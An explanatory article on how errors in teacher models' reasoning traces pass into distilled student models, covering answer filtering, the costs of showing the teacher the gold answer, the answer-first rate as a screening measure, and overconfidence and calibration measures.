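# Errors in distilled reasoning traces: how they pass into fine-tuned models and how to find and correct them before training

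## What distilled reasoning traces are and what can be wrong with them

A reasoning trace, which many researchers call a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a large language model writes before its final answer. Worked solutions by human authors are expensive, so developers often use distillation, in which they train a student model to produce text like a teacher model's traces. The student is usually smaller than the teacher, though in self-distillation both start as the same model. Some of the teacher's mistakes end up in the training text, and the usual training procedure has no way to mark them as mistakes.

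### From prompt to student

A builder starts with prompts, preferably ones with a known reference answer (the gold answer). The teacher writes several traces for each prompt, which differ because a model picks its words partly at random. An answer filter, also called rejection sampling, then keeps only the traces whose final answer matches the gold answer. The remaining traces are used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which the student learns to predict the target text piece by piece.

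In an experiment in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), wrote 16 traces for each of 3,000 mathematics prompts. A checking program sorted the 48,000 traces into 22,222 with a right final answer and 25,778 with a wrong one. An ordinary pipeline would discard the traces with wrong answers, which are more than half of the total.

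The method goes back to *STaR*, by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). They had a six-billion-parameter model write reasoning, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to right answers, and repeated the process. They explicitly assumed that reasoning that leads to a right answer is better reasoning. When the model answered wrongly, they gave it the correct answer and asked it to justify that answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) later linked this practice to weaker student models. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) used a large model's reasoning as an extra training target. Their 770-million-parameter student outperformed the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on one benchmark, using 80% of the available data. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied the method on a much larger scale for *DeepSeek-R1*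 (2025). It collected about 600,000 reasoning samples, keeping only correct responses, added 200,000 samples of other kinds, and released a set of smaller distilled models.

### What the training loss counts

During fine-tuning the student receives the prompt *x* and the teacher's text as a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. At each position the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss for one trace is

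L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the token that the teacher actually wrote at position *t*. Training changes the parameters so as to make this sum smaller. If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the loss (with natural logarithms). If it gave the token 0.01, the position adds 4.6.

The formula has no term for truth and weights every token equally, so a correct subtraction, a wrong subtraction and the words "this clearly proves" all count as targets in the same way. But a token to which the student already assigns a high probability causes almost no change in the parameters, while an unlikely one causes a large change. A bizarre mistake can therefore change the student more, at first, than a routine sound step does, and a builder would want the opposite.

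*Model Sees but Does Not Learn*, by Jang, Lee and colleagues, gives an example of a trace in which a quarter of 120 apples is first calculated as 40, followed by "Wait" and a recalculation that gives 30. Standard SFT trains the student on both results. A student can fit both because they follow different text: 40 comes after the first attempt, and 30 after the announcement of a recalculation. It then learns to make the error first and correct it afterwards. Jang and colleagues instead describe a tug-of-war, in which the wrong step pushes the parameters one way and the correction pulls them back.

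### Scattered errors and regular ones

A student that fits its training text closely reproduces the frequencies in it, so the pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. Suppose that at some step 40% of the traces have the right number and the other 60% are split evenly among six wrong numbers. The student learns a probability of 0.4 for the right number and 0.1 for each wrong one. If it samples from those probabilities, it makes errors as often as its teacher, but if it always takes the most probable token, it gets the right number every time at this step.

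*Transcendence* (2024) makes the general argument that sampling at a low temperature, which concentrates the choice on the most probable tokens, works like a majority vote among the imperfect experts who supplied the data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) explains that the vote helps only if the experts' errors are uncorrelated. If the faulty 60% all make the same error, the vote selects that error.

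There are other reasons to expect some tolerance of scattered errors. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that neural networks learn consistent patterns before they fit the noise in their data. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, suggest that a model can look back past one bad step to the sound steps before it. This would explain why their student models coped far better with local errors, which leave later steps intact, than with global errors, which carry into later steps.

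Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared random errors with regular ones in small models trained from scratch on mathematics. Each problem appeared twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly, so a model that only copied frequencies would give the right solution half of the probability. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one set of problems and followed one false rule per type of problem in another. Models with 86 million parameters gave the right solution 59.0% of the probability against random errors and 48.8% against the false rules. Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. When the models wrote out their own answers, always taking the most probable token, 52.8% were right after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with false rules.

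So the built-in preference for the truth was only nine points, and models below 86 million parameters did not show it on these problems. Yet even those smaller models wrote more right answers after random errors than after regular ones. That fits the voting account, in which scattered wrong answers split their share of the probability, so the right answer can become the most likely one without gaining any. However, models did favor the truth over a different false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication, so the consistency of the errors alone does not determine which answer models prefer.

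Fine-tuning an already trained student shows the regular case more plainly. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to score lists of eight items and to stop after the seventh about a fifth of the time. Before fine-tuning, the students made this error at most once in 808 samples. After fine-tuning on the teachers' text, students from four model families dropped the last item in roughly 19 to 23% of samples, against 19 to 22% for the teachers. Each teacher's most probable output was still a complete list, so an error like this can go unnoticed when a model takes only the most probable tokens and reappear when it samples.

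### Kinds of error

The simplest kind is the factual error, a false statement such as a wrong date, a misstated law or an incorrect sum. It can occur in a trace of any tone, even one that interprets the question correctly.

Overconfidence is more certainty than the evidence or the rate of correct answers justifies, even if the claim turns out to be true. It can appear in the trace's wording ("undoubtedly"), in a probability the trace states, or in the probabilities the model assigns to its own answers.

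Semantic drift is a change in what the question, a term or a quantity means, either during a trace or when someone rewrites it. Each sentence may be reasonable, but the final answer is to a different question.

In incomplete instruction following, the trace or answer meets some of the prompt's requirements and silently omits others. The missing eighth item in Li and colleagues' lists is an example. If the model writes in the trace that it cannot meet a requirement, the reader at least knows about the omission.

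There is no standard taxonomy of errors in reasoning traces. The audit prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists random guessing, skipped steps, logical errors, arithmetic errors and misused definitions, theorems or formulas. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) separates flaws inside a step from flaws between steps, and also draws on two older schemes, PRMBench and ROSCOE. PRMBench covers redundant steps, invalid steps and steps that overlook missing conditions, while ROSCOE scores faithfulness, informativeness and grammar. In the reviewing method in *Chain-of-thought Reviewing and Correction for Time Series Question Answering* (2025), a second model finds the earliest incorrect step and removes it and everything after it, without classifying the error. Overconfidence, drift and incompleteness are working categories, useful mainly for telling a reviewer what to look for.

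These categories also overlap. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined prompts that students had solved before distillation and failed afterwards. In some outputs, overconfidence passed on from the teacher showed up as invented facts. Other outputs repeated themselves, strayed from the instructions or switched labelling schemes halfway. In others, the student reached a correct intermediate answer, began a needless recheck and switched to a wrong answer. These failures are hard to assign to one category.

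A flawed-but-correct trace reaches the right final answer through at least one wrong or unsupported step, which can be of any kind on the list. In one of several examples from Zelikman and colleagues, their model was asked what a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel has run home. It reasoned that "Squirrels are not small dogs" and correctly concluded that the answer was a tree. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) distinguishes six types of flawed-but-correct trace in mathematics, including the "miracle step", where the crucial result appears with no intelligible derivation.

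Traces that reach a correct answer despite an error vary in how serious the error is. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) classified 24 such traces, out of 237 in total. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model corrected it before concluding. Seven had a mistake in a side remark, and another seven had a numerical or algebraic slip that did not affect the requested conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for their answer. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but these results are a reason not to treat every flawed trace with a correct answer as a lucky guess.

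### A worked example

Suppose a shop sold 40, 42 and 39 units in three successive months, and the prompt reads: "Is there a trend? Give a reason and one limitation." The gold answer is "no clear trend". The teacher might return four traces.

| Invented trace | Fault | Answer filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sales rose by 2, then fell by 3. Small moves in both directions do not make a trend. Limitation: three months are too few to rule one out. Answer: no clear trend. | None | Keeps it |
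| Sales dropped from 42 to 39, which proves that demand is falling. Limitation: the data cover only three months. Answer: a clear fall. | Overconfidence | Rejects it |
| Sales barely moved. Costs were steady, so profit was flat, and flat profit means no trend. Limitation: profit over one quarter can mislead. Answer: no clear trend. | Semantic drift, from sales to profit | Keeps it |
| Sales rose by 2, then fell by 3, so they have no steady direction. Answer: no clear trend. | Incomplete instruction following: no limitation | Keeps it |

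The filter passes three traces, two of them faulty. It rejects the overconfident trace only because the overconfidence changed the conclusion. It would pass a trace that says there is certainly no trend and sales will stay near 40 all year, or one with a factual error, such as reporting a rise of 3 followed by a fall of 2.

The profit trace fits more than one category. It drifts, includes an unsupported claim that costs are steady (a form of overconfidence), and is flawed but correct. Every step holds in the trace that leaves out a limitation, so that trace is not strictly flawed but correct. Its fault is the omission, which comparing final answers cannot detect.

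What a student learns from these errors depends on how often they appear. If one trace in a thousand drifts from sales to profit and another drifts to the weather, the student will probably learn little from either. If the teacher leaves out the limitation in a fifth of its answers, Li and colleagues' result with lists suggests that the student will leave it out about as often.

### Right answers and readable reasoning

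A user may want right answers from the student, or may want reasoning that people can read, check and reuse. The evidence suggests that errors in the traces affect these two goals differently. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, the errors had surprisingly little effect on final answers. Students trained only on traces with wrong answers achieved most of the gains in mathematics of those trained on traces with right answers, and the average gap on general reasoning, science and coding tests was also small.

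*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) measured errors in the reasoning steps a model wrote for medical questions. Its step error rate is the share of steps that a judge marked factually wrong, excluding steps the judge could not decide. On the 784 questions that the model answered correctly both before and after distillation, this rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. The total number of errors also rose, from 1,386 to 1,770, even though the distilled model wrote fewer steps. A test of final answers would have shown no change on these questions.

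The two goals can conflict. When DeepSeek rewarded its model for keeping to one language within a trace, performance fell slightly, but the company accepted this because people found the text easier to read. In the sales case, someone who needs only "trend" or "no trend" for a thousand product lines may lose little by training on the trace that switched to profit. But a manager who pastes the student's explanation into a quarterly report could make a claim about profit that nobody has checked.

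## Generating the traces: the cost of showing the teacher the answer

The teacher will fail to solve some problems. For each of these, a builder who has the gold answer can drop the problem, sample more traces in the hope that one reaches the answer, or show the teacher the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it.

Dropping the problems the teacher fails to solve takes no extra compute, but it removes the hardest ones, which may be those the student most needs. Sampling more traces recovers some of them but takes more compute. *HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 64 traces per problem from the open model Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. For about 13% of the hard problems, no trace reached the right answer. When Zelikman and colleagues built STaR, they found that raising the sampling temperature produced more varied attempts,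 but more of them reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Models trained with these extra attempts did worse than models trained without them.

"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" gave the model the answer and had it write a justification, a step called rationalization. In multiple-choice questions, the right option was marked "(CORRECT)", and the mark was later removed so that the training example looked like an unaided solution. With rationalization, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. It rose only from 10.1% to 10.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but rationalization supplied traces for just 0.5% of the training problems there.

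Builders still show the teacher the answer. One pipeline in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5-mini each question and its answer, and has it summarize the steps in between. This is appealing because a trace made this way nearly always ends with the right answer and so passes the answer filter.

### A controlled comparison

Jungseob Lee and colleagues ran a controlled test of this practice in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (July 2026). They used Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, as the teacher and compared answer-conditioned traces, which it writes after seeing the answer, with answer-blind traces, which it writes from the question alone. They kept one correct trace of each kind for each of 935 mathematics problems, then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set with the same recipe. They repeated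 the training with three random seeds.

The table gives the average scores in percent. The differences come from unrounded scores.

| Test | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva (graduate-level science and mathematics) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (harder competition mathematics) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
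| MBPP+ (code) | 68.3 | 58.8 | 9.5 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 72.8 | 63.6 | 9.2 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 54.8 | 54.0 | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 37.6 | 40.2 | −2.6 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 on MATH-500 before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the answer-blind traces left that score about the same, while fine-tuning on the answer-conditioned traces lowered it by 16 points, even though every trace in both sets had passed the answer filter. The two students tied on the easiest of MATH-500's five levels and differed by about 20 points on the two hardest.

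Length does not explain the gap. The answer-conditioned traces were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, so Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its counterpart. A student trained on the shortened traces scored 95.0.

The researchers trained new students for the code tests. The teacher saw a reference solution. Keeping only programs that passed their tests left 379 matched problems. The loss was again nine or ten points, though the HumanEval+ loss was only 1.6 standard errors from zero.

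The multiple-choice rows come from testing the same mathematics-trained students, so they show only that the damage did not spread to multiple-choice questions. Training on answer-conditioned traces for multiple-choice questions can also do damage. Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026) trained students on such traces for questions from the MMLU-Pro test in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*. When the teacher had seen the correct option for every question, the students did worse than with ordinary traces.

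A student can improve with answer-conditioned traces and still do worse than it would have with answer-blind ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had more room to improve than Qwen3-8B, started at 79.6 on MATH-500 and reached 82.4 with answer-conditioned traces and 89.7 with answer-blind ones. *Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports a similar pattern with newer teachers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, and students that were not reasoning models. Its answer-conditioned baseline beat the untrained student in all 16 comparisons but did worse than training on the teacher's ordinary traces in 14. This is weaker evidence, because the paper does not state whether that baseline used only traces written with the answer in view. In such cases, a builder who compares the trained student only with the untrained one would see a gain but miss that answer-blind traces would have produced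 a larger one.

### How a right answer spoils a trace

The teacher samples a trace *c* from p(c | q) when it is given only the question *q*, and from p(c | q, a) when the prompt also includes the answer *a*. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out this difference in 2022 and suggested that the second distribution might be better to search. But the training example includes only *q* and *c*, so the student learns to produce, from the question alone, text that was likely only because the teacher had the answer.

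Suppose the question is how many divisors 360 has, and the gold answer is 24. An answer-blind trace has to factor 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5 and then multiply 4 × 3 × 2. An answer-conditioned trace can open with "this should come to 24" and then confirm that the factorization agrees. Every statement in both traces is true. But if the student has learned the second habit and is given 720, it opens with "this should come to", has to guess a number before doing any work, and then uses the rest of the trace to justify the guess.

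Lee and colleagues measured this habit with the answer-first rate, the share of traces that state the answer within the first fifth of the reasoning:

AFR(C) = (1/|C|) Σ 1[pos(c) < 0.2]

Here C is a set of traces, |C| is their number, and pos(c) is the point where trace *c* first mentions the answer, as a fraction of the trace's length. The bracket equals 1 if that point falls in the first fifth and 0 otherwise. The rate was 26.6% for the answer-blind traces, some of which reach the answer early because the problem is quick to solve, and 47.4% for the answer-conditioned ones. The answer appeared in the first twentieth of the text in 41.9% of the answer-conditioned traces and 13.3% of the answer-blind ones.

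The answer-conditioned student also learned to state its own final answer early. On MATH-500, where no prompt contained an answer, it did so in 48.7% of its traces, against 36.5% for the student with answer-blind training. These figures include wrong answers, which the answer-conditioned student often stated early, but the gap was still 9.4 points on the 387 problems that both students and the original model solved. Part of that gap arises because position was measured as a fraction of trace length, and the answer-conditioned student also wrote longer traces. With a cutoff in characters, the gap shrinks to between two and four points.

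The extra length of the answer-conditioned student's traces is odd, given that it trained on the shorter ones, and it also reduced accuracy. With a budget of 32,768 tokens, this student failed to produce a usable answer on 7.4% of problems, against 0.4% for the answer-blind student. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the student never having learned to derive an unknown answer, so it keeps writing without converging. But unfinished traces account for less than half of the total drop in accuracy. On the problems that both students finished, the answer-conditioned one was still 9.5 points behind.

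### What to ask for when the answer is visible

Showing the teacher the answer mattered much less than the instruction for using it. Lee and colleagues kept the answer visible and changed only the instruction. Asking for reasoning that reaches the answer lowered the MATH-500 score by 16.2 points. The drop was 4.3 points when they told the teacher to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end, and 1.3 and 0.7 points with their two neutral wordings, "final-check" and "out-of-band".

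This comparison may slightly understate the loss from the neutral wordings. Those students used a modified training setup, and the one answer-blind run under that setup scored 96.2 instead of 95.1, which makes the losses 2.5 and 1.9 points. Even so, a builder who has to show the answer should clearly present it as something to check against, not as the conclusion the trace must reach.

Telling the teacher not to reveal the answer can increase the answer's influence on the trace. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a prompt that forbade revealing the answer until the end. They measured how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next token. On their normalized scale, this influence rose from 47.5 to 52.5, even though the answer's words appeared slightly less often. They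 attribute this to the model having to keep track of whatever it must avoid saying. Students trained on these traces did slightly better on some tests but worse on multi-turn conversations, where Qwen3-8B's score fell from 38.2 to 35.5.

Goncharov and colleagues went further and asked the teacher to write a trace as though it were solving the question from scratch, including "natural uncertainty". The students still got worse, so imitating uncertainty is apparently no substitute for actually searching for the answer.

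These results seem at odds with the 4.3-point loss for "derive from scratch", since all of these prompts withhold the answer. One likely difference is that Lee and colleagues' prompt also required a derivation. Another is that the visible "answer" in Peng and colleagues' data was an entire chatbot response, which reveals far more than a number does.

Showing the teacher the answer may also matter less for open-ended requests. In one comparison on ArenaHard, a test of such requests, Peng and colleagues' students scored 44.0 with answer-visible traces and 45.2 with ordinary ones. They scored 48.2 when the model generating the traces first outlined the kinds of step needed (plan, infer, evaluate), without any results, and then filled in the outline. On AIME 2025, their Qwen3-8B student fell from 70.0 to 33.3 after training on answer-visible traces, but its training data lacked competition-level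 mathematics, so it is unclear how much of that drop the visible answer caused.

Showing the teacher the answer is also risky when that answer is incomplete. Yu and colleagues give the example √((x − 1)²) = 2, which has the solutions 3 and −1. A teacher given the answer 3 and asked to explain it can confirm that 3 works and stop there. Their method doesn't use a gold answer. The teacher first writes a brief solution, then derives each step again in separate queries, with instructions to treat the first attempt as possibly wrong. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as teacher, the student Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.3 on MATH-500 when trained on these traces, against 75.3 with ordinary traces, but the method requires an extra call for every step.

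### Screening traces and teachers

The answer-first rate is also useful when a builder inherits traces that are answer-conditioned or whose origin nobody recorded. Lee and colleagues split their 935 answer-conditioned traces into 438 that gave the answer in the first fifth of the trace and 497 that did not, and trained a student on each group. The student trained on the first group scored 64.2 on MATH-500, and the student trained on the second scored 86.2.

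The two groups contain different problems, so the researchers also trained students on the answer-blind traces for each set of problems. Those students scored 94.0 and 94.8, so the choice of problems did not cause the gap between the groups. All four scores come from a single seed. Over three seeds, training on the early traces lowered the score by 16.9 points more than training on the late ones.

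Then they deleted the line in each early trace that first stated the answer. That line was typically about 300 characters long, or 1.4% of the text. After training on the shortened traces, the student scored 88.8 instead of 64.2. A builder could make the same cut by searching the text for the gold answer, without having to judge the reasoning. The cut doesn't fully fix the problem, since answer-blind traces for the same problems gave 94.0.

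The same measure can flag a risky teacher before training. The builder generates a small sample of traces with the answer shown to the teacher and another without it, then subtracts the second sample's answer-first rate from the first's. Across eight reasoning models, this difference correlated at 0.96 with the later loss on MATH-500. The answer-first rate rose by 26.6 points for Qwen3-4B, which had a loss of 29.2 points, but did not rise for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had a loss of 1.2. For Llama-Nemotron-8B, the loss predicted before training was 17.4 points, and the actual loss was 17.6.

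Eight models is a small sample, and Lee and colleagues excluded a ninth because both of its students collapsed into endless repetition. Each model in this test was also trained on its own traces. Models trained on another model's traces can score lower too. Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 points with Llama-Nemotron-8B as the teacher and 10.2 with GLM-Z1-9B. A smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B, lost an average of 6.9 points when trained on Qwen3-8B's traces, but results across the three seeds ranged from a loss of 16.8 to a gain of 0.2.

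### When showing the answer has helped

The teacher could have solved the problems discussed so far without seeing the answers. Lee and colleagues also tested whether answer-conditioned traces help when used only for problems the teacher failed to solve. They added STaR-style traces for those problems to a set of answer-blind traces, and both models they trained did worse than if the problems had been dropped. Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 fell from 95.2 to 91.2 when the added traces made up 45.8% of the mixture. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score fell from 92.2 to 90.7 when they made up 27.6%.

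Goncharov and colleagues had a more encouraging result. They left correct traces alone and had the teacher continue each wrong one until it reached the right option, as if it had noticed its own mistake. This did not clearly improve students' accuracy, but it did not reduce it either. Average accuracy was 52.5%, against 51.6% for uncorrected traces, when students had 4,096 tokens to think, and practically the same with half that budget.

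Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, found a larger benefit for questions that come with supporting documents. On MuSiQue, where the student must combine facts from several passages, training on STaR-style traces gave 51.0% exact answers, against 42.6% for training only on the model's own correct traces. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a related test not used in training, the figures were 61.3% and 52.1%. The documents probably explain the larger benefit, because a teacher that has the answer can point to the sentences that support it, and the student will have such sentences in its prompt too. However, accuracy on QuALITY, a test of long-text comprehension, was four points lower with STaR-style traces.

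Zhang and colleagues delay the hint until the teacher has started reasoning without the answer. A program finds where the teacher's uncertainty rises most sharply within the first third of the trace. The teacher gets a hint just before that point and continues from its own reasoning. A filter then discards the 20% of repaired traces that look most like shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues report that this produces better students than ordinary answer filtering, but their method also changes the order of training, so the benefit of the late hint alone is uncertain.

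The most developed case for inferring traces from answers is *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026). Korman began with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, after reinforcement learning (training that rewards right answers) had stopped improving it. A second copy, the inverse model, learned to reconstruct the first model's successful traces from the question and the answer. The first model had written those traces without seeing the answer, so the inverse model had real searches to imitate. At first the inverse model tended to ignore the answer. Korman fixed this by adding a training term that pushed it to assign higher probability to traces that led to right answers than to traces that led to wrong ones.

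The filter also differs. An inferred trace enters the training set only if the original model, given the question and the trace but not the answer, then answers correctly. Korman concedes that a trace simply repeating the answer would pass. Problems the model already solved every time get no inferred trace, and in most runs Korman mixed the inferred traces with the model's own correct ones.

One of the two tasks was Countdown, in which the model must combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. With 75, 7, 7 and 4 and a target of 244, the original model failed all 32 attempts. The inverse model, which had the finished expression, divided 244 by 4 to get 61 and then made 61 from the other three numbers. After training on such traces, the student used the same plan on its own.

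On hard Countdown problems, which the original model solved at most a quarter of the time, training on the inferred traces raised first-attempt success from 8% to 19%. Training only on the model's own correct traces gave 13%, and further reinforcement learning gave 23%. With 32 attempts per problem, training on the inferred traces gave a higher success rate than either alternative. On hard GSM8K problems, success rose from 7% to 15%, but training only on the model's own correct traces gave 13%.

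Three differences could explain why Korman found gains where Lee and colleagues found losses. The advantage was much smaller on GSM8K, where the answer is a single number, than on Countdown, where the answer is a complete expression that gives away most of the solution. Korman's filter also checks that a trace is useful to a model that hasn't been shown the answer, while an ordinary answer filter checks only the trace's final answer. Finally, Korman's model had a lot of room to improve on the hard problems, while Qwen3-8B already scored close to the maximum on MATH-500. Neither experiment separates these explanations.

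The results may also be closer than they look. Across all GSM8K problems, not just the hard ones, the first-attempt success of Korman's student fell from 82% to 76% when all the training traces were inferred, and to 80% when half were. The student could solve some problems it couldn't before, but it became slightly less reliable on the rest. A builder whose student will mostly face ordinary problems should probably generate traces without showing the teacher the answer, and drop the problems that remain unsolved. If the hard problems matter most, it is worth making a minority of the traces inferred and testing whether the student can still solve the easy problems.

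## Overconfident reasoning: how to recognise it and how students learn it

In the sales example, one trace includes the claim that a drop from 42 to 39 units "proves that demand is falling". One month's drop can't prove that, and a reader can see the problem from the text alone. Overconfidence is often harder to spot, partly because researchers use the word for three different things.

Assertive wording states a claim more strongly than the evidence allows. In the sales trace, for example, the evidence supports "suggests" but not "proves". Searching for words such as "clearly" won't find this error reliably, because they are sometimes justified, as in "clearly, 40 + 2 = 42". A reader has to compare each strong claim with the evidence for it in the trace.

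A stated probability is a number the model writes to say how likely its answer is to be right, such as "Confidence: 0.9". That number is too high if answers given with 0.9 confidence are right less than 90% of the time. A single trace is not enough to judge this, because a model that is rightly 90% confident will still be wrong one time in ten.

Token probabilities are too sharp if the model puts nearly all the probability on one continuation and that continuation is often wrong. The probabilities don't appear in the text, so a builder needs separate access to them to check for this problem.

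A model can be overconfident in one of these ways but not another. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will commit to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, its confidence is 20 points too high.

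Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this comparison to answers with different levels of confidence. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin *b* and N is the total. In the example all the answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.20.

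The Brier score compares each confidence cᵢ with the outcome rᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − rᵢ)²

Each of the 70 right answers adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each of the 30 wrong ones adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 25, which divided by 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.25. Lower is better on both measures.

If the model had stated 70% every time, its ECE would be zero, but its Brier score would fall only to 0.21. The model would still give right and wrong answers the same confidence, so a user couldn't tell which ones to check. Researchers therefore often report a ranking measure as well, most commonly AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

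A model's token probabilities are not necessarily more trustworthy than the confidence it states. When Xi and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it answered 72.9% correctly. Its expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, was 0.178 for its stated confidence and 0.251 for the average probability of its answer tokens. On three harder sets of factual questions, the errors were 0.542 and 0.695, respectively.

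Calibration is also harder to interpret for a long trace than for a single answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that calibrated confidence in each step does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole trace. For example, suppose that every trace has ten steps and that the model's confidence in each step is 95% and calibrated. If the errors all occur in the same 5% of traces, the other 95% are free of errors, but if no trace has more than one error, only 50% are.

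### Traces without expressed doubt

Removing expressions of doubt from a student's training text can make it overconfident. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, tested this with five models. They told each model to proceed "without expressing uncertainty or doubt", collected 800 traces that still reached the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. The table gives the percentage of problems from the 2024 AIME competition (AIME24) solved on the first attempt.

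| Model | Before (%) | After training on traces without doubt (%) | Problems lost, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3 | 6.7 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7 | 10.0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0 | 43.3 | 11 |

AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the drop from 13.3 to 6.7 means two problems solved instead of four, and the drop from 16.7 to 3.3 means one instead of five. Chance could account for much of these drops, but it is a less likely explanation for the largest model's drop from 24 problems to 13. The experiment also had no comparison group trained on ordinary traces, so the fine-tuning itself may have caused part of the loss.

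Writing down a doubt can evidently help a model recover from an error. Kim and colleagues cut failed traces short at various points, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% of the failed attempts then reached the right answer, although the phrase gave no hint of where the error was. When they cut a trace at 90% of its length and inserted nothing, the model almost never recovered. They argue that a model builds each step on the text so far, so a doubt is useful only once the model has written it down. This is a little too strong, because later steps can also draw on internal states from earlier ones.

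Models' unprompted doubts are not very accurate. When four reasoning models went back over earlier work that had no visible error, Kim and colleagues found that the work was wrong in only 24.4% of cases, on average. Most of these doubts were therefore unnecessary, but some caught errors that nothing else in the trace would reveal.

A follow-up by largely the same researchers, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), includes the missing comparison group. They counted ten doubt markers: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". On 100 fairly hard problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote an average of 182.5 markers per trace. When the prompt included a full worked solution, the average fell to 8.8. The traces also shrank from 13,054 tokens to 1,873, but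 the rate of markers still fell, from about 14 per thousand tokens to about 5.

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct traces of each kind.

| Test | Before | Ordinary traces | Traces written with the solution in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 54.8 | 51.0 | 20.2 |
| AIME25 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 12.7 |
| AMC23 (easier competition) | 89.1 | 87.7 | 57.0 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 65.5 |

Fine-tuning on ordinary traces changed little, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the problem. But besides expressing less doubt, the other set is much shorter, and its teacher could see the solution. Seeing the solution can itself do damage, as with the answer-conditioned traces above.

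In another experiment, Kim and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of doubt by penalizing the model during reinforcement learning for every doubt marker, even in correct answers. Its answers became shorter and its accuracy fell.

### Where surer reasoning helped

The best evidence that shorter, more confident reasoning can help comes from SDPO, a form of on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from text it has written itself. The student writes an answer, and a copy of the model that is also given a correct solution assigns its own probabilities to each token of that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the copy's.

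SDPO gave better results than ordinary reinforcement learning on science questions, tool use and programming problems, with much shorter answers and fewer expressions of doubt. In mathematics it gave worse results, lowering DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's AIME24 score by about 40%.

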